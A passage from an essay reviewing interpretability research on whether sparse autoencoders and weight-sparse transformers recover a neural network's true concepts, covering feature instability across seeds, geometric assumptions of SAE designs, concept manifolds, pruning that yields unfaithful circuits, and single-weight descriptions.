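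Some flexibility is still useful. Bob stored whether a passage was French and the exclusive-or of "French" and "question", so he had no direction for "question". A slightly non-linear map would find it in those two entries, but a powerful enough map would also find it in the raw letters. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers therefore can't make a method tolerant just by loosening its assumptions, because they need some of them for a positive result to be informative.

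### Structures with an intended meaning

A similar problem arises when designers build a structure into the learner and expect training to use it in a particular way. Training optimizes only the loss, which doesn't include how the designers meant each part to be used.

A designer who wants a readable model of the world might write a simulation of chemistry and let a search algorithm choose only the starting arrangement of atoms and a rule for turning the simulation's state into predictions. She plans to find diamonds in the model by looking for carbon atoms in the right pattern. But a detailed enough simulation of chemistry can contain a computer. The search might select an arrangement of atoms that forms a computer running an entirely different model of the world, because that model makes better predictions. Any carbon patterns the designer found would then be parts of the computer, rather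 than the model's representation of diamonds.

Some structures leave less room for this. A convolutional layer in an image network applies the same weights at every position, so moving an object across the image moves the layer's response in the same way, however the network is trained. A cap on the number of nonzero weights is just as binding, and it guarantees a sparse network. But it doesn't guarantee that each remaining connection will have a meaning people can recognize, which the designer also hopes for. In the dictionary of dogs and poodles, training achieved sparsity by merging the concepts that sparsity was supposed to separate.

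## What sparse autoencoders recover and what they miss

An SAE relies on the crude assumption that a network's concepts are sparse and roughly linear, and its training objective has no term for meaning. If that assumption were badly wrong, we might expect sparse dictionary features that each respond to a jumble of unrelated passages.

Researchers have found many dictionary features that people can name. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists language-model features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases or to Hebrew script. It also lists vision-model features that respond to barbers or to the shadows of dogs, and protein-model features that correspond to binding sites. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early paper arguing that SAEs find such features.

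Sophisticus can fairly claim this as evidence of tolerance, since nobody specified bridges or Hebrew as features for the SAEs to find. But his argument also requires that the network itself use these features, and our being able to name them doesn't show that it does.

### Nameable features in untrained networks

One way to check is to train an SAE on the activations of a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers ask a language model to describe each dictionary feature, then score each description by how well it predicts which passages activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for both kinds of transformer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the result a little more cautiously in their survey, as similar average scores in several of the settings tested.

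A random transformer still starts by giving every word its own vector, and it probably carries much of that information from layer to layer. An SAE could then find an entry for percentage signs, and the description "percentage signs" would be accurate. But the pattern would come from the text, because the network has learned no concepts.

If descriptions can score well when there is no learned concept to find, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found one. The control doesn't show that dictionary features from trained networks are illusions, and a trained network may well have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

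### One network, many dictionaries

If a network has a definite set of features and SAEs recover them, two SAEs trained on the same network should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

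On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 32,000 entries shared 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 entries shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one of them.

Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two features' directions had a similarity of only 0.10.

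Perhaps each SAE draws a different sample from a much larger set of real features. If so, larger dictionaries should overlap more once they begin to exhaust the set, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. This doesn't rule out the sampling explanation, because larger dictionaries may use their extra entries for rare features, and there may be enough of these that each dictionary learns different ones. Paulo and Belrose prefer the explanation that an SAE gives one of many useful ways to divide the space of activations.

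A larger experiment suggests that the optimists and the pessimists are both partly right. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which leveled off at around 8%.

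The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, and in a separate test deleted four times as many unstable ones, because those are active less often. Deleting the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while descriptions of stable ones more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

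Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. The entries for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because SAEs can represent the same plane with many different sets of directions.

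When the same researchers trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the descriptions could still score well, but the stable share of the dictionary collapsed. This supports Sophisticus, because a large part of the trained network's dictionary depends on something learned in training that SAEs repeatedly find.

But a reproducible feature can still be wrong. SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active entries, though they reconstructed activations less accurately. With the L1 penalty, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But this penalty also favors blended entries, such as the one for "dog" and "poodle", and these are probably just as reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also states in its subtitle that good performance doesn't guarantee agreement.

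*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) found similar instability in vision models. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds, matched dictionary entries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The paper suggests that roughly half the concepts reappear when the seed changes and the other half are new, but the same average could also mean that every concept shifts by a moderate amount.

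Their remedy limits where a dictionary entry can point. In an *archetypal SAE*, every entry is a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

The rows of $A$ are activations and the rows of $D$ are dictionary entries, so each entry has to lie inside the region that the activations enclose. A relaxed version allows entries to fall slightly outside it. These SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs.

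However, the constraint can exclude the true direction. Suppose the only activations are $0$, $p$ ("dog") and $p+c$ ("dog" and "poodle"). The true direction $c$ lies outside the triangle they form, so an archetypal SAE could not learn it, even with a small relaxation of the constraint. The SAE could learn the blend $p+c$ instead, in which case its dictionary would be more stable but would contain the wrong concept.

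Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would find *canonical units*, a unique and complete list of a network's indivisible features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for completeness by adding entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of these entries improved the smaller SAE, which meant it had been missing information. They then trained *meta-SAEs* on the decoder directions of another SAE and found that its entries often broke down into combinations of simpler ones. A larger dictionary therefore captures information that a smaller one misses, but some of its entries are compounds. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

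### The geometry that each design assumes

Which concepts an SAE finds also depends on how it decides that an entry is active. In an SAE with a ReLU, an entry with encoder weights $w$ and constant $b$ is active when

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

The boundary of this region is flat, so the entry can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each entry, have the same limitation.

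Suppose a network stores "cold", "warm" and "hot" as the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. An entry can isolate "cold" or "hot" with a single cut-off, but any cut-off that includes "warm" also includes one of the others. If the three are equally common, the best entry for "warm" is active on every warm input and every hot one, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

In a TopK SAE, an entry is active only if it is among the $K$ strongest, so the region of inputs that activates it depends on the other entries and can have a more flexible shape. Hindupur and colleagues show that this design suits concepts separated by their angle from the origin. The design also implicitly assumes that all concepts are equally complicated, because every input gets the same number of active entries.

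They tested these predictions on clusters of artificial data, each representing one concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU entries had a perfect F1 score for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never scored above 0.5 for one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another experiment, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when $K$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a $K$ that suited the low-dimensional clusters was too small for the high-dimensional ones. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs mostly adapted to the differences in dimension.

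To show that these assumptions caused the failures, Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE without them. Their *SpaDE* measures how far an activation is from a set of learned prototypes and activates the nearest ones, and the number of active entries can vary. Its best entries had perfect scores for both clusters in the plane, for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for a few of the ten image classes tested in DINOv2.

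SpaDE relies on its own assumption that concepts are separated by distance. It may divide concepts too finely, and the experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another. The image classes were human labels, such as "gas pump" and "French horn". A high score shows that an entry matches the label, but DINOv2 may divide up images differently.

This is awkward for Sophisticus because all these designs are sparse, and their differences look like minor technical choices. If those choices affect which concepts an SAE finds, knowing that the world is roughly sparse isn't enough to find the right ones. But Hindupur and colleagues could predict from the geometry what each design would miss, so at least some of the failures are systematic.

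### Concepts with curved shapes

Language models represent some concepts as curved shapes rather than single directions. The days of the week form a cycle, for example, and models tend to represent them as a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) found such low-dimensional curved shapes, or *manifolds*, for dates, ages, temperatures and colors in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers, so the model seems to use the shape.

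An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. It can *capture* the whole manifold with a small group of entries that work like coordinates, *shatter* it so that each entry covers one part, or *dilute* it across many overlapping and partly redundant entries.

A simple example shows why sparsity tends to break up the shape. Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1. Three dictionary directions, 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct every point on the circle, usually with two of them active. If the nearer direction is at an angle $\phi$ from the point and the next is at $120^\circ - \phi$, the L1 norm of the reconstruction is

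$$2\cos(60^\circ - \phi)$$

The L1 norm averages about 1.65 around the circle, but it is always 1 with a separate entry for each day. If the dictionary is large enough, the L1 penalty therefore favors seven entries with obvious labels. The labels are right, but no single entry shows that the days form a cycle.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data containing 48 manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices, embedded in 128 dimensions, with only a few present at once. TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best with a budget of about four active entries. With a smaller budget, entries mixed unrelated manifolds, and with a larger one, the SAEs diluted the manifolds. The SAEs could recover the manifolds, but this depended on a setting that researchers wouldn't know in advance.

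They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, at several sizes and levels of sparsity. All of them needed far more entries to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some entries for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. A researcher who looked at one of the last-digit entries alone would struggle to guess that it belonged to a timeline.

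An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve the information about the shape. Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the pieces back together with an *Ising model*, a method from physics. It estimates how strongly each pair of entries tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each entry is. The method regrouped the entries for temperature, color and political bias, and also found an unfamiliar manifold that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers consider it an unreliable workaround until someone designs a tool that looks for whole shapes.

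These results also help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into patches. On this view, two SAEs with no entries in common could still have found the same concept, but a researcher who treats each entry as a concept would miss this.

### Nested and correlated concepts

Standard SAEs choose all their active entries in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this works well only when the entries are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a dictionary has similar directions for "dog" and "wolf", with a cosine of 0.8, and a direction for "snow" that is perpendicular to both. An activation contains "dog" at strength 1 and "snow" at strength 0.5. Projecting it onto the three directions gives

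$$\text{dog: } 1, \qquad \text{wolf: } 0.8, \qquad \text{snow: } 0.5$$

If it could choose only two features, an encoder that relied on these projections would choose "dog" and "wolf" and miss the snow, even though there is no wolf. A trained encoder can learn weights that correct for some of this overlap, but it still has to make the correction in one step.

*Matching pursuit* chooses entries one at a time:

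1. Find the entry that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that entry's contribution.
3. Find the entry that best matches what is left, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the example, it first chooses "dog" at strength 1. Only the snow is left, so the projection onto "wolf" falls to zero and it chooses "snow" next. Both concepts and both strengths are correct.

Costa and colleagues built this procedure into an SAE, *MP-SAE*, and tested it on images of handwritten digits. It reconstructed them better than four standard designs at every level of sparsity tried. The features it selected first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen-stroke details. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), applies the same design to larger networks. It reports that MP-SAE recovered hierarchical features that standard SAEs missed, but warns that the design may work poorly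 on other kinds of structure, including flat or entangled concepts.

The repair also works less well when similar concepts really do occur together. If "dog" and "wolf" are both present at strength 1, each has a projection of 1.8. If matching pursuit chooses "dog" first, it gives "dog" the full 1.8 and leaves only 0.36 for "wolf". It attributes most of what the two concepts share to the one it chooses first, which is reasonable only when the other is absent.

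This also matters for nested concepts, because a poodle is always also a dog. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on image representations from three networks. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad feature was usually active whenever the narrower one was. They then checked whether the links made sense and whether the strengths of linked features rose and fell together.

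Even an ordinary TopK SAE learned some hierarchical structure. On CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, about a third of the SAE's features fitted into sensible groups. Another design, which has to reconstruct each activation at several levels of sparsity, was the only one to produce many hierarchies more than two levels deep. For example, it learned a feature for birds, a narrower one for chickens, and still narrower ones for roosters, hens and eggs. It also put angels among the birds, presumably because of their wings.

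The features' strengths were less consistent than their groups. Feature absorption can switch off a broad feature altogether when a narrower one is active. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both features are active but "dog" tends to be weaker when "poodle" is stronger. A researcher might find both concepts and label them correctly, but still misjudge how strongly the network represents a dog.

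In one SAE with a built-in hierarchy, parent and child features were reliably active together, but the links between them had little meaning, and the supposed children were often more general than their parents. MP-SAE, by contrast, discouraged similar features from being active together so effectively that, on CLIP, there was no hierarchy left to measure. Its dictionary may still have contained the concepts, because the test can only link features that are active on the same inputs.

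The main patterns were similar across the three networks, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how people train SAEs rather than to the networks. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent hierarchies could be more useful than a sparser one without them. If so, the sparsity assumption that made SAEs attractive may need to be weakened.

### Three assumptions about features

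Better geometry won't help if a network's features don't form a dictionary at all. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, separates three assumptions that people often treat as one:

1. Each feature is a single number.
2. Researchers can approximately read that number by projecting the activation onto a direction.
3. The activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction.

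Bushnaq guesses that the second assumption is mostly right and the other two are wrong. The loops and surfaces that Bhalla and colleagues found are evidence against the first. The third is easier to overlook because it seems to follow from the other two, but Bushnaq gives a counterexample showing that it doesn't.

He imagines a network with features for 1,000 animals and for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal direction is a particular combination of the attribute directions, so all of them fit in a space of 50 dimensions. When an animal is present, we can write the activation in terms of animals or in terms of attributes:

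$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j g_j$$

Some of the network's circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, perhaps to infer that a furry animal could bother someone with allergies. The network therefore uses all 1,050 features. But the animal features and the attribute features each sum to $x$, so adding them all gives $2x$. A dictionary with all 1,050 entries could reconstruct $x$ by halving every strength, but the strengths would then no longer match the numbers that the circuits read.

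A sparsity penalty would probably favor animal features over attribute features, because one animal feature can replace as many as 50 attribute features. Circuits for elephant facts would then look simple, while a circuit that reads "size" would appear to depend on a thousand animal features. With a dictionary of only attribute features, the circuits for size would look simple and those for elephant facts would look complicated.

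Bushnaq argues that the elephant direction is special because particular circuits respond to it. One could object that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is only a bundle of them, but he replies that the same argument would make neurons the real units, since they make up every feature too. He suggests starting with the circuits, by splitting the network's weights into simple parts and checking which directions each part reads and writes.

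This is a thought experiment, and it is unknown how often real networks are like this. Bushnaq expects it to be common, because little pushes a network's circuits to divide up an activation in the same way. If he is right, an SAE trained on such a network could be unable to recover the ontology even with a perfect sparsity penalty, the right number of entries and unlimited data.

### Are SAE features closer to the truth than neurons?

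The advantage of SAEs over raw neurons may be smaller than it once looked, though Sophisticus could accept all these failures and still maintain that SAEs bring researchers closer to the true concepts than raw neurons do.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., ICML 2026) found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers were as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. These layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units of the computation, unlike most directions. In a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behavior. In questions that led from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons handled individual steps, and changing them changed the model's output.

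*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAE features with the key-value memories a transformer already contains, and finds only a small difference in how interpretable they are.

Neither result shows that each neuron stands for one concept. A hundred neurons could control verb agreement even if every one of them also did something else. But if neurons give equally small circuits, sparse circuits are no longer a reason to think that SAE features are closer to the truth. Neurons are also certainly part of the network, whereas a dictionary feature may be an artefact of the SAE. Sophisticus would need to show that dictionary features match what the network computes more closely than neurons do, and none of these comparisons shows that.

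SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, and the usual measure can understate this gap. Suppose a language model has a prediction loss of 2, deleting the activations raises it to 13, and replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction raises it to only 3. The SAE has "recovered" 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, but a model with a loss of 3 is much worse than one with a loss of 2. Bushnaq estimated informally that inserting an SAE usually reduces a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. The unexplained part of the activations therefore contains some of the information the model uses to make predictions.

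Even very good performance on a practical task wouldn't show that an SAE had found the network's own concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish recovering a network's features from describing them, explaining the network's computation, and being useful for a task. In one benchmark of controlling which language a model writes in, a simple direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, while an SAE-based method scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE.

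Even if editing a direction changes a network's behavior, the network may not normally use that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited a direction made of two parts. The first tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, while the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the answer by passing information from the first part to the second, a route the network did not use on its own.

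Direct measurements of recovery come mainly from artificial data, where researchers know the true features. With a real language model, they have to rely on indirect signs such as stability, descriptions and the effects of edits. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that recovery can fail for several separate reasons. A researcher who searches a dictionary for a grammatical distinction and doesn't find it can't tell the reason from the failed search alone. They may have chosen the wrong layer, or the SAE may assume the wrong geometry or sparsity. The training text may contain too few examples, or the encoder may fail to choose the right entries from an adequate dictionary.

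## What happened when sparse structure was built into training

Sophisticus's step from convergence to tolerance looked stronger for training constraints than for reading tools, because a network can adapt to a constraint as it learns. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues published in November 2025, and presented at the ICML conference in 2026, provide a test of that step. The researchers built one crude guess into training, that a readable network has few connections, and then looked at what the network learned.

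### Twenty small tasks in Python

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by OpenAI's language models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one, the model must choose a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the program defined the variable as a set or a string.

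For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. They attached an on-off switch to every *node*, which may be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input (*mean ablation*). They then used an optimizer to search for the fewest nodes that would keep the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit's size is its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

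Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Freezing only the circuit for a task made the model much worse at that task.

Part of the 16-fold gap comes from counting edges. If ten nodes read from ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse network may have only a few. A later replication counted nodes instead, which is a stricter comparison.

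### How the network closes a string

The clearest circuit is the one for quotation marks. It relies on attention, which lets one position in a text collect information from earlier ones. Each earlier position has a *key* and a *value*, which is the information to copy. The attention head compares the current position's *query* with each key to determine how much attention each earlier position gets.

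In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A much later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark, copies its type to the end of the string, and predicts the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its four main components have only 41 edges, including those to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think a researcher might be able to understand it without knowing the task in advance. One of its channels also kept its meaning in ordinary code, where it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this example because it was clean, and say other nodes are less clean.

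This is a good result for Sophisticus. The constraint includes nothing about quotation marks, and its details are fairly arbitrary, but the network still learned two variables that a programmer would recognize. One of those details came from a bug, which made the model's embeddings and biases become sparse in a short burst in the middle of training instead of gradually. Fixing the bug made both the predictions and the circuits very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in. The bug therefore had little effect on loss or circuit size, but the researchers did not check whether the two versions learned the same concepts.

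### A prediction about long lists

In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Each opening bracket activates a few detector channels in the sparse model. An attention head averages these detections over all the text so far and writes the result to a single residual channel. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model predicts two brackets if the average is above it.

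This average measures how common opening brackets are, although Gao and colleagues call it the nesting depth. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model closes it with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, because it raises the average.

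The researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then got the model to make them. They confirmed that the unpruned model fails on long lists and that its failures correlate with the strength of the channel that holds the average. They then tested dense models of similar capability, which also failed on long lists.

This is direct evidence that constrained and ordinary networks share a mechanism. It is more convincing than a similarity score because a circuit in the sparse model led to a surprising prediction that held in dense models. If the constraint had made the sparse model count brackets in an unusual way, we would have little reason to expect dense models to make the same mistake.

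This is only one case. Dense models may fail on long lists for a different reason, since several ways of counting brackets could get worse with distance. A stronger test would be to look for a direction in the dense model that weakens as the list grows, then restore its strength and see whether the mistake goes away. The shared method could also come from the architecture rather than from Python, since both networks are transformers and averaging over earlier text is about the easiest operation for an attention head.

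Gao and colleagues also report that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens well or poorly. The correlation is about as high as between two dense models trained with different random seeds. But networks can behave alike without using the same concepts.

The other circuits were harder to read than the one for quotation marks. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the 59 other components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. For the task with sets and strings, they could describe only part of the computation. The researchers had chosen all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less so than in dense models.

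### Circuits that pruning can invent

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. He measured circuit size by the number of nodes on three English tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, choosing whether to end a sentence with a period or a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less impressive.

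Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. Normally, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about ten nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a method that finds explanations for things the network doesn't do is clearly a problem.

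His other evidence comes from comparing the circuits with the full models. In one circuit for pronouns, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The pruned head still worked because it kept only values that were close to zero for every word except names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but not in the full model.

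The most worrying result concerns prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the answer from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule, which is always wrong when the genders match.

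A commenter on Drori's post explained how this can happen. Suppose four nodes push toward an answer with strengths of $+2$, $+2$, $-2$ and $-2$, so their effects cancel. If the optimizer can freeze any of the nodes, it can freeze the two negative ones and get a push of $+4$ that never occurs in the full model. The commenter suggests testing a circuit by letting an adversary decide which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to freeze. A real circuit should work whichever nodes are frozen, while the false one would fail if the adversary reactivated the negative nodes.

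Drori blames the pruning method and says his results have little bearing on sparse training itself. This matters for the tolerance premise because a sparse network could have perfectly readable concepts that a bad pruning method misrepresents. The problem with pruning also affects some of Gao and colleagues' claims less than others. They checked part of their account of the quotation-mark circuit across the whole training distribution, and their predictions about the bracket circuit came true in the unpruned model, so both circuits have some support that doesn't depend on pruning.

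The 16-fold difference depends entirely on this procedure. Both kinds of network went through it, so a difference may well remain under a better procedure, but its size could change. Drori also set frozen nodes to zero instead of to their average (mean ablation), which gave him smaller circuits. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter, however, had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits.

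Gao and colleagues don't claim full faithfulness either. They would like to be able to swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing without affecting the output, but their circuits pass this test for some tasks and fail it for others. The level of sparsity may also matter, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models from three random seeds at each of several sparsity levels to measure how much.

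### One weight at a time

One way to avoid the pruning problem is not to prune. In July 2026, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed a single weight from an intact network and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model looked at those places and wrote short Python functions to describe them, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". The researchers then tested each function $f$ by removing the weight everywhere except where $f$ was true:

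$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the network's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is its loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is its loss with the weight present only where $f$ is true. The *inverse* is the recovery calculated with the weight present only where $f$ is false. A good description needs a high recovery and a low inverse, so each description's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse.

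Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where $f$ is true leaves an increase of only 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00095, the inverse is 0.05. The score is 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.75. The function $f$ also has to be false at least half the time, because a function that is always true would have perfect recovery without describing anything.

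The researchers tried this on Gao and colleagues' Python model, a sparse model and a dense model from Drori's experiment, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test required a reliably high average score over ten such samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples, stricter test |
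|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the figures from the easier test, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The preprint's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The stricter figures are the better guide because chance agreement with one sample accounts for most of the dense models' apparent success.

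Drori's objection doesn't apply here, because nobody searched for a combination of deletions that would produce the right answer. The results therefore support the sparse models themselves, including one of Drori's. More influential weights are easier to describe, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the stricter test.

A dense network can spread one job over so many weights that removing any one has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. Its low score in the comparison with sparse models shows that single weights are the wrong units for reading it, but it may still have readable concepts in some other form.

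The concepts the method found in sparse models were also very simple. Most descriptions depended only on whether the current token belonged to a short list, and none involved tracking anything across a passage, such as whether a string was still open. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights mattered for numbers with one, two and three digits. This is more detailed than the label "number", but it tells us when each weight matters, not what the network does with it. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed some rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four networks always ranked in the same order.

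So at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short description. Some of them may do things that these Python functions can't express, such as recognizing that a phrase refers to a person. Others have so little effect that there may not be much to explain.

### The price of a constraint

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. One team member has called this range quite pessimistic, because they focused on getting the method to work at all and put little effort into efficiency. He thinks the gap could shrink a lot but will probably never close.

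Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip's circuits for this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while its other circuits can perform only about 60 trillion. A network whose nonzero weights are scattered can't make good use of the faster circuits, which could slow it down by a factor of 16. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which wastes more computing power.

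Size is the other limit. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. Even if the method worked on larger models, circuits for complicated behavior might be far too large for a person to read.

Gao and colleagues' results partly support one commenter's claim that a light constraint leaves a network about as messy as before and a heavy one cripples it. In a network of a given total size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. However, widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions. A little activation sparsity also improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality, but too much made it worse. At least in small models,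 there are useful settings between the two extremes.

It is less clear how a researcher would recognize the best sparse model. Gao and colleagues also forced every node in a circuit to take just two values, on and off, and measured how well the circuit still worked. Such a node is simpler to explain, because one only has to explain when it is active and not how strongly. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this measure, though the results were noisy, whereas models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits. A researcher looking for the network's true concepts would therefore choose a different model depending on which of these two reasonable measures of interpretability they used.

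The same commenter suggests that performance could be the guide. On this view, a constraint hurts performance only if it makes the true ontology harder for the network to find. A constraint that matches the ontology should improve performance, because the network has less to search for. For example, convolution means that an image network doesn't have to learn about dogs separately in each corner of a photograph.

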